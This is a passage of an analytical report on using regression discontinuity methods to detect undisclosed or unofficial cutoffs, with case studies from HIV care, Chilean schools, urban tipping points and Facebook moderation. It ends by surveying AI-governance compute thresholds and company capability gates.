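The difference kernel estimator chooses the candidate cutoff with the largest estimated gap. If the true cutoff is among the candidates and the auditor keeps the same bandwidth, the estimated gap at the chosen cutoff is therefore at least as large as the one at the true cutoff. It can easily be larger, because the choice depends partly on noise.

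In the earlier example with 90 models, noise of 3 incidents and 22 separate comparisons, the largest gap was typically about 6.5 incidents when no gate existed. If one of the 22 comparisons is exactly at a real gate that prevents 3 incidents, the largest gap is typically about 6.6, and it occurs at the right comparison only about one time in seven. An auditor who reported the largest gap would report an effect more than twice the true size, probably at the wrong cutoff and possibly with the wrong sign.

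With 900 models and the same two-point windows, the search finds the gate about four times in five, and the largest gap is typically about 3.0. The exaggeration fades as the sample grows, as the theorem implies. According to Porter and Yu, when there is no jump, the largest gap that arises by chance shrinks in proportion to √(log n/(nh)), only slightly more slowly than ordinary noise. But many AI audits would cover closer to 90 models than 900.

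Like an ordinary p-value, an ordinary confidence interval around the winning gap doesn't correct for the search.

### Splitting the sample

The standard remedy is to divide the cases at random into two halves, find the cutoff in one half and measure the effect in the other. If a run of lucky models determined the cutoff in the first half, that run will not reappear in the second except by coincidence. The search therefore doesn't exaggerate the estimated effect, although a misplaced cutoff still makes the estimate too small. Underestimating the effect is usually the safer error for an auditor, since a gap that also appears in the second half is unlikely to be a product of the search.

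Splitting the data greatly reduces accuracy in small samples, because each step gets only half the models. With 900 models, 450 go to the search, so an error of three models in the cutoff is 0.6 points on the score instead of 0.3. In a ten-point window, that error shrinks the estimated effect by 23 percent instead of 12. The standard error of the effect also rises from 0.85 to 1.2. With 90 models, each half has 45, and an error of three models is six points. The expected estimate is then about +1, so the auditor would conclude that review causes incidents.

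Swapping the halves and averaging the two effect estimates recovers some of the precision lost by splitting the data. It also provides a check, because cutoff estimates that are far apart suggest that neither is correct. In that case, the average combines effects at two different scores and has no clear meaning.

Splitting works only if the halves are independent. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) describes this problem in another setting, where an analyst has many estimates of the same effect and splits them into two sets. After the split, the fitted values no longer directly influence the later calibration, but the estimates remain correlated because they all come from the same observations. Models from one developer could also be correlated, since they often share training data and safety methods. An auditor should keep all of a developer's models in the same half, even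 though this makes the halves less alike.

If the auditor has review records, they can use those to locate the cutoff and keep all the outcome data for measuring the effect, as Herlands and colleagues do in their automated search. This shifts some of the exaggeration to the compliance rate, because the search favours places where the share of reviewed models jumped by luck. The ratio is less distorted, because if more of the models above the chosen point happened to get a review, they should also have had fewer incidents.

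### A joint Bayesian model

Kowalska and colleagues argue that the cutoff and the effect should be estimated together. Their model, LoTTA (Local Trimmed Taylor Approximation), does this using the treatment records and the outcomes. They describe it as the first RD model that carries uncertainty about the cutoff through to the estimated effect. The model is Bayesian, so the researcher starts with a prior, which states which values are plausible before seeing the data, and then uses the data to update it to a posterior.

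The first part is the treatment curve, which gives the probability of treatment at each score. On each side of the cutoff, it is two connected straight lines, neither of which may slope downward. Kowalska and colleagues chose this shape as a compromise between a flat line on each side and a very flexible curve. Flat lines would give the wrong size for the jump when the probability also rises gradually. A very flexible curve could fit the jump as a steep climb, leaving no cutoff to estimate.

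The curve must also jump at the cutoff by at least the minimum compliance rate, 0.2 by default. This makes the cutoff's location identifiable, because a curve with no jump would fit equally well with any assumed cutoff. It also keeps the denominator of the fuzzy ratio away from zero.

The second part is the outcome curve. Near the cutoff c it is a straight line, and further away it gains two more terms:

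near c: f(x) = a + b(x − c)
further away: f(x) = a + b(x − c) + q(x − c)² + r(x − c)³

Each side has its own a, b, q and r. The difference between the two values of a is the jump in the outcome. The near and far segments on each side share a and b, so distant cases help stabilize the line at the cutoff, while q and r account for the curvature further out. The model also allows more noise in the far segments, so poorly fitting cases there have less influence. It treats the points where the straight lines end as unknowns, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a bandwidth.

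The two curves share the same cutoff, c. A candidate cutoff is plausible if both curves fit well when they break there. For each of many thousands of plausible combinations of values, the program divides the outcome jump by the treatment jump to get the effect. The spread of these effects gives the interval. If the data fit several cutoffs that imply different effects, the interval widens. Kowalska and colleagues also recommend plotting the effect against the cutoff to show whether the effect depends on where the cutoff is.

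The prior for the cutoff can be uniform over a range or concentrated around an expected value. If the published cutoff is a hazard score of 70, an auditor might allow any value from 60 to 80. The range should be chosen carefully, because a model that gives 85 zero prior probability cannot place the cutoff there, whatever the records show. For scores on a coarse grid, Kowalska and colleagues use a discrete prior.

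They also provide a version for yes/no outcomes, which Porter and Yu's theorem excludes. In this version, if the share of models with a serious incident drops by 40 percentage points at the cutoff, the treatment probability must jump by at least 0.4, because treatment can't reduce any model's chance of an incident by more than 100 percentage points.

### Why fit both curves at once?

The alternative is to use a cut posterior. The researcher first estimates the cutoff from the treatment records alone, then passes the plausible cutoffs to the outcome model, so outcomes can't influence the cutoff estimate.

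Kowalska and colleagues object that a cutoff estimated from yes/no treatment records can easily be slightly off, which biases the estimated effect. If the treatment works, the outcomes also jump at the cutoff, but a cut posterior ignores that jump when locating it. In their simulated dataset of 500 cases with a compliance rate of 0.3, the treatment records happened to point to the wrong cutoff. The cut posterior pulled the effect toward zero, while the joint model used the outcomes to correct the cutoff and recovered a clearly negative effect. In a second dataset with the same treatment records but no effect, the outcomes couldn't correct the cutoff, but the error did little harm because the outcomes had no jump anywhere.

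These two datasets have deliberately awkward treatment records, so they show what can happen but not how often. The joint approach also brings back some of the risk of exaggeration, because outcomes again help to choose the cutoff. The model limits that risk by averaging over plausible cutoffs instead of keeping only the best-fitting one, and by requiring candidates to fit both the outcomes and the treatment records. An auditor with enough data could still split it and use the held-out half as a check.

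### The simulations

Kowalska and colleagues tested LoTTA on 1,000 simulated datasets of 500 cases each for every scenario. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and only about 19 percent of cases fell above the true cutoff of 0. The prior for the cutoff was uniform from −0.8 to 0.2, a range containing more than 80 percent of the scores.

The simulations used three outcome curves: a polynomial with a jump of 0.17, a smoother non-polynomial curve with a jump of −0.2, and a curve with no jump. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, about half the size of the two nonzero jumps. The benchmark was local linear regression with the true cutoff.

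The table gives LoTTA's result first and the benchmark's second. Coverage is the share of datasets in which the 95 percent interval contained the true effect.

| Compliance rate | True effect | Coverage | Median absolute error | Median interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.31 | 98% / 93% | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.63 / 0.54 |
| 0.55 | −0.36 | 99% / 92% | 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.58 / 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 100% / 96% | 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.47 / 0.32 |
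| 0.30 | 0.57 | 99% / 89% | 0.11 / 0.24 | 0.93 / 1.49 |
| 0.30 | −0.67 | 99% / 89% | 0.12 / 0.26 | 0.86 / 1.48 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 99% / 99% | 0.10 / 0.11 | 1.07 / 0.65 |

LoTTA had smaller typical errors in every row, even though the benchmark was given the cutoff. At the lower compliance rate, LoTTA identified the sign of a real effect in 71 and 78 percent of datasets, compared with 21 and 30 percent for the benchmark.

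Knowing the cutoff may still help, because LoTTA had other information that the benchmark lacked. It assumed that the treatment curve never falls and that it jumps by at least 0.2, and both assumptions were true in the simulated data. Local linear regression sometimes estimated a treatment jump close to zero and then divided by it, producing absurd effects. In one scenario, where the true effect was −0.67, its root mean squared error was over 15,000. *The moment is here* (2025), which proposes a wider class of estimators for fuzzy designs, calls this weakness of the ratio the "moment problem". LoTTA also does better on medians, which are less sensitive to such cases. Comparing LoTTA with itself, with and without the cutoff, would be a fairer test of how much an unknown cutoff worsens the estimates, but Kowalska and colleagues don't report that comparison for fuzzy designs.

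In sharp designs where both methods were given the cutoff, LoTTA's coverage was 97 to 99 percent and the benchmark's was 92 or 93 percent. LoTTA's errors were also slightly smaller. Its coverage was almost always 98 percent or more, which suggests that its intervals are wider than they need to be, a mild fault for an audit.

The cutoff was harder to locate when the treatment had no effect. At a compliance rate of 0.3, the root mean squared error of the cutoff was 0.02 and 0.04 with a real effect and 0.11 without one. On the invented gate's 90-point range, that last error would be about five points. The effect estimate was still close to zero, so someone who only wanted the effect would lose little, but a regulator checking where a company applies its safeguards would have learned almost nothing.

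### What the model assumes

LoTTA assumes that everyone making the decisions used one fixed cutoff. It therefore doesn't suit a company that had different limits for different products, or that changed its limit during the period, unless the auditor can separate the cases first. It also assumes that the probability of treatment never falls as the score rises. A regulator that reviewed moderately hazardous models but banned the most hazardous ones without review would violate this assumption. Finally, LoTTA assumes that the outcome doesn't jump anywhere except at the cutoff, so another rule that takes effect at a nearby score could distort the estimates.

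LoTTA assumes a minimum jump in the probability of treatment, so it will estimate a cutoff even when there isn't one. The warning sign is an estimated jump, or compliance rate, concentrated near that minimum. Kowalska and colleagues show this with chemotherapy records for 1,923 patients, where a common guideline recommends treatment at a score of 26 or more. The model divided its probability mainly between cutoffs of 25 and 26, and the estimated jump was skewed toward the minimum of 0.2. When they lowered the minimum to 0.1, the estimate peaked around 0.19. They concluded that treatment probably rose steeply over several scores instead of jumping at one, and that the design was invalid.

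Hinne, Leeftink and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian model averaging for nonparametric discontinuity design*, address part of this problem more directly. They argue that most discontinuity analyses are overconfident because they presume the effect exists, so they average over models with and without an effect. LoTTA has no comparable model in which the treatment probability doesn't jump.

Sample size is a more immediate obstacle for AI audits. Kowalska and colleagues recommend LoTTA for "relatively small or noisy datasets", but their simulated datasets had 500 cases. The model has 23 unknown quantities, and its default settings require at least 25 cases in the outer segment on each side. With 90 evenly spread models, a gate at 70 just meets that requirement, since about 30 models score higher. With fewer than 50 models, no cutoff location can meet it. An auditor could relax the settings, but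 the answer would depend heavily on the priors. Computing time is a smaller concern. One simulated dataset took about four minutes on a laptop, but a real one with 6,819 cases took 13 hours.

### Later work

Kowalska (2025) released the model as *LoTTA*, a free package for the statistical language R. Version 0.1.1 appeared in July 2025 and was still current in May 2026. *Package 'LoTTA'* describes functions that accept either a known or a suspected cutoff and support two types of prior for it.

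Newer methods could help with other parts of an audit, but they don't solve the problem of an unknown cutoff. *Optimal estimation for regression discontinuity design with binary outcomes* (2025) develops an estimator for yes/no outcomes, and its leading case has a single known cutoff. *The moment is here* assumes that the treatment probability jumps at one known point. An auditor who used an estimated cutoff in either method would get an interval that leaves out the uncertainty about the cutoff's location.

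*Testing Identification Conditions of LATE in Fuzzy Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hsu, Shiu and Wan, 2023) derives four inequalities that must hold for the fuzzy ratio to measure the average effect among compliers. A violation would be evidence of defiers or of some other change at the cutoff. The test assumes the cutoff is known, so an auditor should also run it on cases that weren't used to find the cutoff.

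## Where has an undisclosed or unofficial cutoff been recovered from records?

The most detailed case comes from public HIV clinics in rural South Africa, where staff seem to have applied a slightly more generous limit than the national guideline's. HIV destroys immune cells called CD4 cells, so doctors judge how far the infection has progressed by counting these cells in a microlitre of blood. From August 2011, patients with a count below 350 were eligible for immediate antiretroviral therapy under the guideline. Patients with higher counts had to wait and return every six months for another test, unless they had a severe HIV-related illness.

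In *Treatment eligibility and retention in clinical HIV care*, Bor, Fox and colleagues (2017) used the rule to study whether starting therapy at once keeps patients in care. They studied 11,306 people who had a first CD4 test at 17 clinics and a hospital in the Hlabisa sub-district. Just above a count of 350, 18 percent started therapy within six months, compared with 43 percent just below, so 25 percent were compliers. A year later, 32 percent of patients just above the line were still in care, compared with 50 percent just below it. Among compliers, immediate therapy raised retention by an estimated 70 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 42 to 98.

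The study's running variable was unusually trustworthy. The laboratory sent each result straight to the research database, and nobody knew a patient's count when drawing the blood. CD4 measurements also vary randomly between samples, so chance largely determined which side of 350 a borderline patient fell on. Bor and colleagues found no bunching of patients on either side of 350, and no clear differences between the two sides in age, sex, clinic or date of testing.

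### A cutoff of 355

Kowalska and colleagues reanalyzed a public version of these records, using the 6,819 patients with counts between 50 and 950. The number is smaller probably because researchers could measure retention only for people who joined early enough. They used LoTTA, their Bayesian model for unknown cutoffs, and gave every value from 300 to 400 the same prior probability. They estimated the cutoff at 355, with a 95 percent interval from 354 to 358. The result was the same when they used only the 3,507 patients with counts between 200 and 500.

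The table compares LoTTA with local linear regression at each of the two cutoffs. Kowalska and colleagues define deferred therapy as the treatment, so their effects are negative. The table reverses the signs to show the effect of immediate therapy. Effects are in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Patients | Method | Compliance rate | Effect on retention |
|---|---|---|---|
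| 6,819 | Local linear, cutoff 350 | 19 (11 to 28) | 64 (29 to 99) |
| 6,819 | Local linear, cutoff 355 | 26 (17 to 34) | 55 (24 to 85) |
| 6,819 | LoTTA, cutoff estimated | 28 (20 to 33) | 56 (38 to 85) |
| 3,507 | Local linear, cutoff 350 | 9 (−5 to 22) | 47 (−48 to 143) |
| 3,507 | Local linear, cutoff 355 | 19 (5 to 33) | 47 (−17 to 112) |
| 3,507 | LoTTA, cutoff estimated | 27 (20 to 32) | 63 (31 to 97) |

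With the full data, someone asking only whether early therapy keeps people in care would reach the same conclusion at either cutoff. In their abstract, Kowalska and colleagues call effect estimates at the wrong cutoff "meaningless", but that seems too strong for these three rows, which they describe as fairly similar.

The trimmed data support their warning better. At 350, the interval for the compliance rate includes zero, and the interval for the effect runs up to 143 points, although no treatment can raise retention by more than 100. One likely reason is that the software chose a narrower bandwidth for the shorter range, so an error of five cells would distort the estimates more. With weights that fall steadily to zero, a bandwidth of about 36 would make a true jump of 28 points look like 9.

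LoTTA's results barely changed, partly because it assumes a compliance rate of at least 20 percent. That minimum doesn't seem to have created the cutoff, though. The most likely compliance rate was well above it, and Kowalska and colleagues found the same cutoff when they fitted the treatment records alone.

### Why earlier checks had passed 350

*A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik, 2023) had already applied most of the standard checks to the same records, and none of them detected the problem. An auditor would probably run the same checks.

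The first two checks were for sorting. The number of patients didn't change abruptly at 350 (p = 0.19 and 0.20), and none of 18 baseline characteristics differed significantly there. These are good reasons to think that nobody manipulated the counts. But they don't show whether the staff used 350, because both checks would probably also have passed at 340 or 360, where patients' ages and clinics don't change abruptly either.

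Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik also checked whether the cutoff affected treatment strongly enough. They compared the share of patients starting therapy on each side of 350, within a window around it, and obtained an F-statistic of about 698, far above the usual requirements. A cutoff a few cells away would also produce a large difference between the two sides.

They then ran a donut-hole test, repeating the analysis without patients at 349, 350 and 351 to check that a few people next to the line weren't driving the result. If the operative cutoff was 355, patients with counts of 350 to 354 were on the wrong side of the assumed line. The hole removed only those at 350 and 351, while one reaching up to 354 would have removed them all. The estimated jump in treatment grew slightly, from 21 to 23 points.

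The guide also tested two placebo cutoffs, 300 and 400, where no jump should appear, and found no jump at either. However, none of the windows around them included 355. The windows around 300 reached up only to 330 and 336, and those around 400 reached down only to 361 and 356.

The estimate at 350 looked sound because a five-cell error in the cutoff removes only about a quarter of the jump, given the guide's bandwidth of 114 cells and steadily falling weights. A true compliance rate of 28 percent would then appear as 21 percent, which is what Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik reported. Kowalska and colleagues also suspect that the compliance rate at 350 was misleadingly high because 350 is so close to the real cutoff.

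The guide's second method did point to a problem. It compared plain averages in a narrow window, from 346 to 354, where the baseline characteristics were well balanced. The 58 patients at 350 or above should have been much less likely to start therapy than the 62 below. Instead, they were 2 percentage points more likely to, with an interval from 15 points less likely to 19 points more likely. Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik attributed this to the small sample and wrote that the intervals covered their main estimates. That is true for retention, but the interval for therapy excludes the main estimate, a drop of 21 points.

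A cutoff of 355 explains this result because it puts everyone in the window on the same side. It also fits the next window, from 340 to 360. Of the 127 patients there with counts of 350 or more, 69 had counts of at least 355. If the chance of starting therapy dropped by 26 points at 355, the average drop across all 127 would be about 14 points, which matches the guide's figure. In two wider windows, the drop grew to 21 and 25 points, as expected when patients with counts from 350 up to 355 make up a smaller share of the total.

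### How secure is the finding?

The choice between 350 and 355 depends heavily on the 58 patients in between, fewer than 1 percent of the sample. Their records make a full-sized jump at 350 unlikely. They are weaker evidence that every clinic used exactly 355, because a mixture of limits across clinics could look similar in so few cases. LoTTA assumes a single cutoff, so its narrow interval doesn't account for such a mixture. The trimmed data are a subset of the same patients, so they don't independently confirm the result.

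Later records might settle whether the cutoff was 350 or 355. *Effect of eliminating CD4-count thresholds on HIV treatment initiation in South Africa* covers the same programme until the end of 2013 and includes 19,279 patients with a first test after the 350 rule began. Roughly 8,000 of them joined after the period that Bor and colleagues studied. A researcher could test the two values against each other in these later patients without searching for a cutoff again, provided the clinics hadn't changed their practice.

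Nobody has documented why the cutoff shifted. Kowalska and colleagues mention rounding and mistakes in communication or record-keeping as general ways a cutoff can shift, but they had no information about how these clinics applied the guideline. Rounding counts to the nearest ten would produce a cutoff of 355 if staff treated a rounded count of 350 as eligible, or 345 if they excluded it, as the guideline did. Rounding is only a guess, and asking the clinics would test it better than further statistics would.

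The reason for the cutoff at 355 matters for estimating the effect of therapy, as well as for judging compliance with the guideline. If doctors were only rounding, the comparison at 355 would still be valid. But Kowalska and colleagues point out that doctors who knowingly break a rule might give their patients more attention. Patients just below 355 could then have received better care in other ways, and the estimate would combine the effects of therapy and attention.

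### Schools in Chile

The researchers in the HIV study had a published value to compare with the records, but Chay, McEwan and Urquiola (2005) had to infer the cutoffs from the data. *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions That Use Test Scores* studies Chile's 900 Schools Program, which used an administrative rule to give extra resources to schools with low average test scores.

Their paper is mainly about a problem that affects any programme that selects on a noisy score. A school's average in one year depends partly on luck, such as an unusually weak group of pupils. Schools with very low averages have had more than their share of bad luck, so they tend to improve the next year even without help. For example, if a fifth of the variation between schools is temporary noise, schools scoring 10 points below the mean will score about 2 points higher the next year on average. An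 evaluator who compares their scores before and after the programme will credit it with those 2 points. Chay and colleagues found that conventional methods overstated the effects of such programmes for this reason.

RD avoids the problem because schools just below and just above the cutoff had about equally bad luck. The noise even helps, as it did with the CD4 counts, by making it harder for a school to control which side it lands on. But the researcher needs the score that the officials used, which was one particular year's average, including its noise. Another year's average, or a better estimate of the school's true quality, would turn the jump into a gradual slope and make the cutoff hard to find.

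### Tipping points in American cities

Some cutoffs don't come from a rule, such as the tipping points in residential segregation that Thomas Schelling described in 1971. In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (2008), Card, Mas and Rothstein looked for these tipping points in census data from 1970 to 2000. Each decade's sample had 35,000 to just over 40,000 census tracts (areas of about 4,000 people) in 104 to 114 metropolitan areas.

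The running variable was a tract's minority share at the start of a decade. The outcome was the change in its white population over the next ten years, as a percentage of the tract's initial population. Card and colleagues expected the tipping point to differ between cities, so they searched for it separately in each city and excluded cities with fewer than 100 tracts.

They used two search methods. The first was a threshold regression that fitted one average on each side of the cutoff and considered cutoffs up to a minority share of 50 percent. This worked well in large cities, but in smaller ones it sometimes picked a point determined by a few outliers. The second relied on a pattern they had seen in many cities, where the change in white population stays fairly level at low minority shares, falls steeply, and then levels off again. They fitted a smooth curve to each city's data and chose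 the minority share at which a tract's white population changed at the city's average rate. That point normally lies on the steep part of the curve.

| Decade | Average tipping point, first method | Average tipping point, second method | Change in white population growth at the tipping point, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | 9.0% | 11.9% | −12 points |
| 1980–1990 | 11.7% | 13.5% | −14 points |
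| 1990–2000 | 14.0% | 14.5% | −7 points |

The averages are close, but the two methods' estimates were within one percentage point of each other in only about a third of cities. Within each decade, the correlation between their estimates was between 0.55 and 0.73. So the data show clearly that white population growth drops at low minority shares, but a particular city's tipping point is often uncertain.

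To avoid exaggerating the jumps, Card and colleagues located the tipping points with a random two-thirds of each city's tracts and measured the jumps with the remaining third. They used the larger share for the search because it needed more data within each city, while they could pool cities to measure the jumps. When they used the full sample for both steps, the jumps were somewhat larger.

Their search also returned a tipping point for Pittsburgh in the 1980s, but Card and colleagues identified it as an exception because the city's graph shows a smooth V shape with no visible break. They had no rulebook to check their estimates against, but the estimates followed two patterns that purely random search results wouldn't. Cities with high tipping points in one decade tended to have high ones in the next, and tipping points were higher where surveys found white residents to be more tolerant.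 In a follow-up, Card and his co-authors found that neighbourhoods below the tipping point attracted both white and minority residents, which suggests that mixed neighbourhoods can be stable until they cross it.

Tipping is a behavioural change, so it doesn't have to be abrupt. Card and colleagues expected some tracts slightly below the tipping point to tip after a sudden shift in demand, and thought the exact point might vary within a city. Either would turn a jump into a steep slope, so they counted a steep slope as evidence of tipping too. An auditor checking a company's threshold would have to be stricter, because staff discretion can produce the same slope.

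### Automated moderation on Facebook

Automated decisions should suit these methods well, because a computer applies the same cutoff to every case and can store the score, and a large platform makes millions of decisions. But researchers who study these systems often work with the company or otherwise know the threshold, so they don't need to search for it.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, examined 412 million comments that American adults posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one threshold from the default view, and above a second, higher threshold it deleted the comment and warned the author. The researchers, one of whom worked at Facebook's owner, Meta,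 knew both thresholds but published them only as symbols, without their values.

The design was fuzzy because users could report a comment that scored below a threshold, and other systems could exempt one that scored above it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues took the first comment in each thread that scored within 0.05 of a threshold and counted what happened afterwards. They ran a second analysis with the first such comment by each user.

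In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deletion reduced the number of later comments by 13 (95 percent interval 5 to 21) and the number that Facebook hid or deleted by 0.95 (0.30 to 1.59). These are large effects, since similar threads just below the threshold averaged about 28 later comments and 1.5 hidden or deleted ones. Part of the reduction came from people other than the one whose comment was deleted. In longer threads, the researchers found no clear effect.

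Deletion also changed commenters' behaviour. In the week after a deletion, users with no recent violations posted 4.6 fewer comments than similar users just below the threshold, who posted about 13. Facebook also intervened against them about half as often. After four weeks, the researchers could no longer detect a drop in commenting, but the reduction in rule-breaking remained. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect in any of these analyses.

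The study can't show what either action would achieve at a different score. It also doesn't compare deletion with leaving a comment alone, because Facebook would have hidden most comments just below the deletion threshold. An auditor of a company with several levels of safeguards would face the same difficulty, since the comparison at each threshold shows only the effect of moving up one level.

An outsider who had the scores and later interventions, but no record of which comments Facebook deleted, might have been able to locate the deletion threshold without Meta's help. The short-thread analysis used 190,885 threads, a small fraction of the original 412 million comments, and deletion reduced later interventions by only 0.058 standard deviations. If the computer had deleted every comment above the threshold and none below, the planning rule based on Hansen's formula would give a margin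 of about 3,300 threads on either side. If the threads were evenly spread over the band around the threshold, the margin would be only 0.002 on the classifier's scale, rising to about 0.007 with a compliance rate of one half.

These figures are rough, but they show how much a large sample can make up for a weak effect. The outsider would still need the scores, which platforms don't normally publish. Even with 868,632 short threads, the outsider could not find the hiding threshold from these outcomes, because hiding didn't measurably change them. To find it, they would need a record of which comments Facebook had hidden.

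A simpler case is Wikipedia's system for automatically flagging edits. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite a sharp RD study of it, which found that flagging made moderation fairer. Anyone with the scores and flags could find the threshold by sorting the edits by score.

### Hospital alerts and child-welfare scores

*Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) discusses hospital early warning systems, which repeatedly calculate a risk score from a patient's vital signs and alert staff when it crosses a known threshold. A researcher needs one score per patient, and the highest one from the stay is an obvious choice because it shows whether the patient ever crossed the threshold.

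An alert can change the scores that follow it. Suppose the threshold is 7 and a patient would have reached 9 without help. If the alert at 7 brings a doctor who stops the decline, the patient's highest recorded score is 7. A patient who peaked at 6 never triggered an alert, so that score was not lowered by one. The patients recorded at 7 therefore include some who were much sicker than those at 6, and comparing the two groups will understate the alert's benefit. Patients will also pile up just above the threshold, which a researcher could mistake for sorting.

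This problem affects the estimated effect more than the estimated cutoff. If alerts depend only on the score, each patient's highest score still separates those who triggered an alert from those who didn't, so it can reveal an undisclosed threshold. To measure the effect, a researcher could use a score recorded before any treatment, but this would misclassify patients who crossed the threshold later. Bor and colleagues did something similar with HIV patients. They used each patient's first CD4 count and considered only therapy that began within six months, because patients still waiting at that point were tested again.

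In Allegheny County, child-welfare hotline workers use an automated risk score and their own judgment to decide whether to investigate a report of possible abuse or neglect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes the tool, which computes the score from hundreds of pieces of administrative data, and guidelines that strongly encourage an investigation for the highest-scoring cases. Workers may still decide otherwise, so the cutoff they apply in practice could differ from the one in the guidelines, or there could be no clear cutoff at all.

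The paper studies how workers responded to erroneous scores and doesn't try to locate a cutoff, but such errors matter to anyone who does. If the tool displays a wrong score and the county later corrects it, workers' decisions will follow the score they saw. Their cutoff could then be obvious in the displayed scores but blurred in the corrected ones.

### What made recovery possible

A few changes to the data would have hidden the HIV finding. A random sample of 90 patients would have included, on average, fewer than one with a count between 350 and 354, too few to distinguish a cutoff of 350 from one of 355. If the database had rounded counts to the nearest 50, patients just below and just above 355 would all have been recorded as 350. If each of the 17 clinics had chosen its own limit, the single drop would have split into many drops, too small to find without analyzing each clinic separately.

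The other studies depended on the same conditions. Card and colleagues could estimate a separate tipping point for each city only because each city had at least 100 tracts and the census measured the minority share in every tract. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could measure fairly small effects, despite the exceptions, because Facebook's computers applied one threshold to a stored score.

None of these researchers faced an organization trying to hide its cutoff. The South African guideline was public, no organization sets neighbourhood tipping points, and a Meta employee helped analyze the company's thresholds. The HIV reanalysis is the closest to an audit because it used individual laboratory scores and treatment records from thousands of people to challenge an official value.

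## Where can official and operative thresholds differ in AI governance?

The South African clinics compared each patient's laboratory result with one published number. AI laws also set numerical thresholds, but developers calculate their own models' scores, and outsiders rarely see those scores. Developers also set their own thresholds, most of which depend on a judgement about what a model can do.

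### Thresholds in law

One European law and three American ones single out the most capable models, and all four use training compute as a running variable. The American laws are all based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Law | Running variable and official cutoff | What crossing triggers | Who sees the number |
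|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, model testing, risk mitigation, incident reports | The developer and the European Commission |
| California, SB 53 | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue above $500 million for most duties | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | The developer |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | The developer |
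| Illinois, SB 315 | Compute and revenue, on the same model | Similar duties, plus third-party audits | The developer, and possibly its auditor |

Under the EU's AI Act, crossing 10²⁵ FLOP creates only a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk". The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold case by case, as the American think tank Third Way notes, based on factors including the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. Another factor is the model's impact on the market, which the Act presumes to be high once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

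This makes 10²⁵ FLOP the official cutoff of a fuzzy design. The extra duties may not apply to some models above it and may apply to some below it.

A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute condition or learning that it will, so the duty can begin before training has used 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. An auditor could learn from that list which models received the treatment, but not how much training compute each one used.

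The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists powers to request information, access models for testing, impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover, and order a model's withdrawal. It says the Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and can use its formal powers when dialogue isn't enough.

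California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has two running variables: training compute and developer revenue. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A frontier developer counts as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million. Most requirements apply only when both thresholds are exceeded (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company with revenue of $400 million and a model at 2×10²⁶ operations would have to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents, but not publish a safety framework. A model at 5×10²⁵ operations triggers none of these duties, whatever its developer's revenue.

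A company can become a frontier developer before it has finished a frontier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the definition includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of one. As in Europe, the relevant compute figure can therefore be the amount a developer plans to use, rather than the amount it has already used.

Legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed a provision letting the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation. California therefore has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold.

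New York's RAISE Act originally set a minimum training cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. Amendments in March 2026 dropped both provisions in favour of California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation. New York still has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while California normally allows 15 days. Illinois based its law on those of the other two states and became the first state to require third-party audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

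SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose how much compute they used. The California Legislature also exempted incident reports and developers' assessments of risk from internal use from the state's public records law. An outside auditor would therefore lack the running variable, compute, and much of the treatment record. Analysts also disagree about whether the law covers any current models. The Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that outsiders thought a few models exceeded the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, whereas Brookings wrote that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above current models.

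### Company gates based on capability

A deployment gate lets a company release a model, or release it without extra safeguards, only if a measured quantity is on the permitted side of a threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks with similar rules. But most of their official cutoffs are verbal descriptions rather than values of a measured quantity, so they don't provide the running variable that regression discontinuity requires.

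The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. An internal group reviews test results and other evidence, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

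Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also describes capabilities in words. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The third version of the policy, published in February 2026, relies more on regular risk reports and less on fixed commitments. In Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the corresponding thresholds are "critical capability levels", such as the ability to give attackers substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks.

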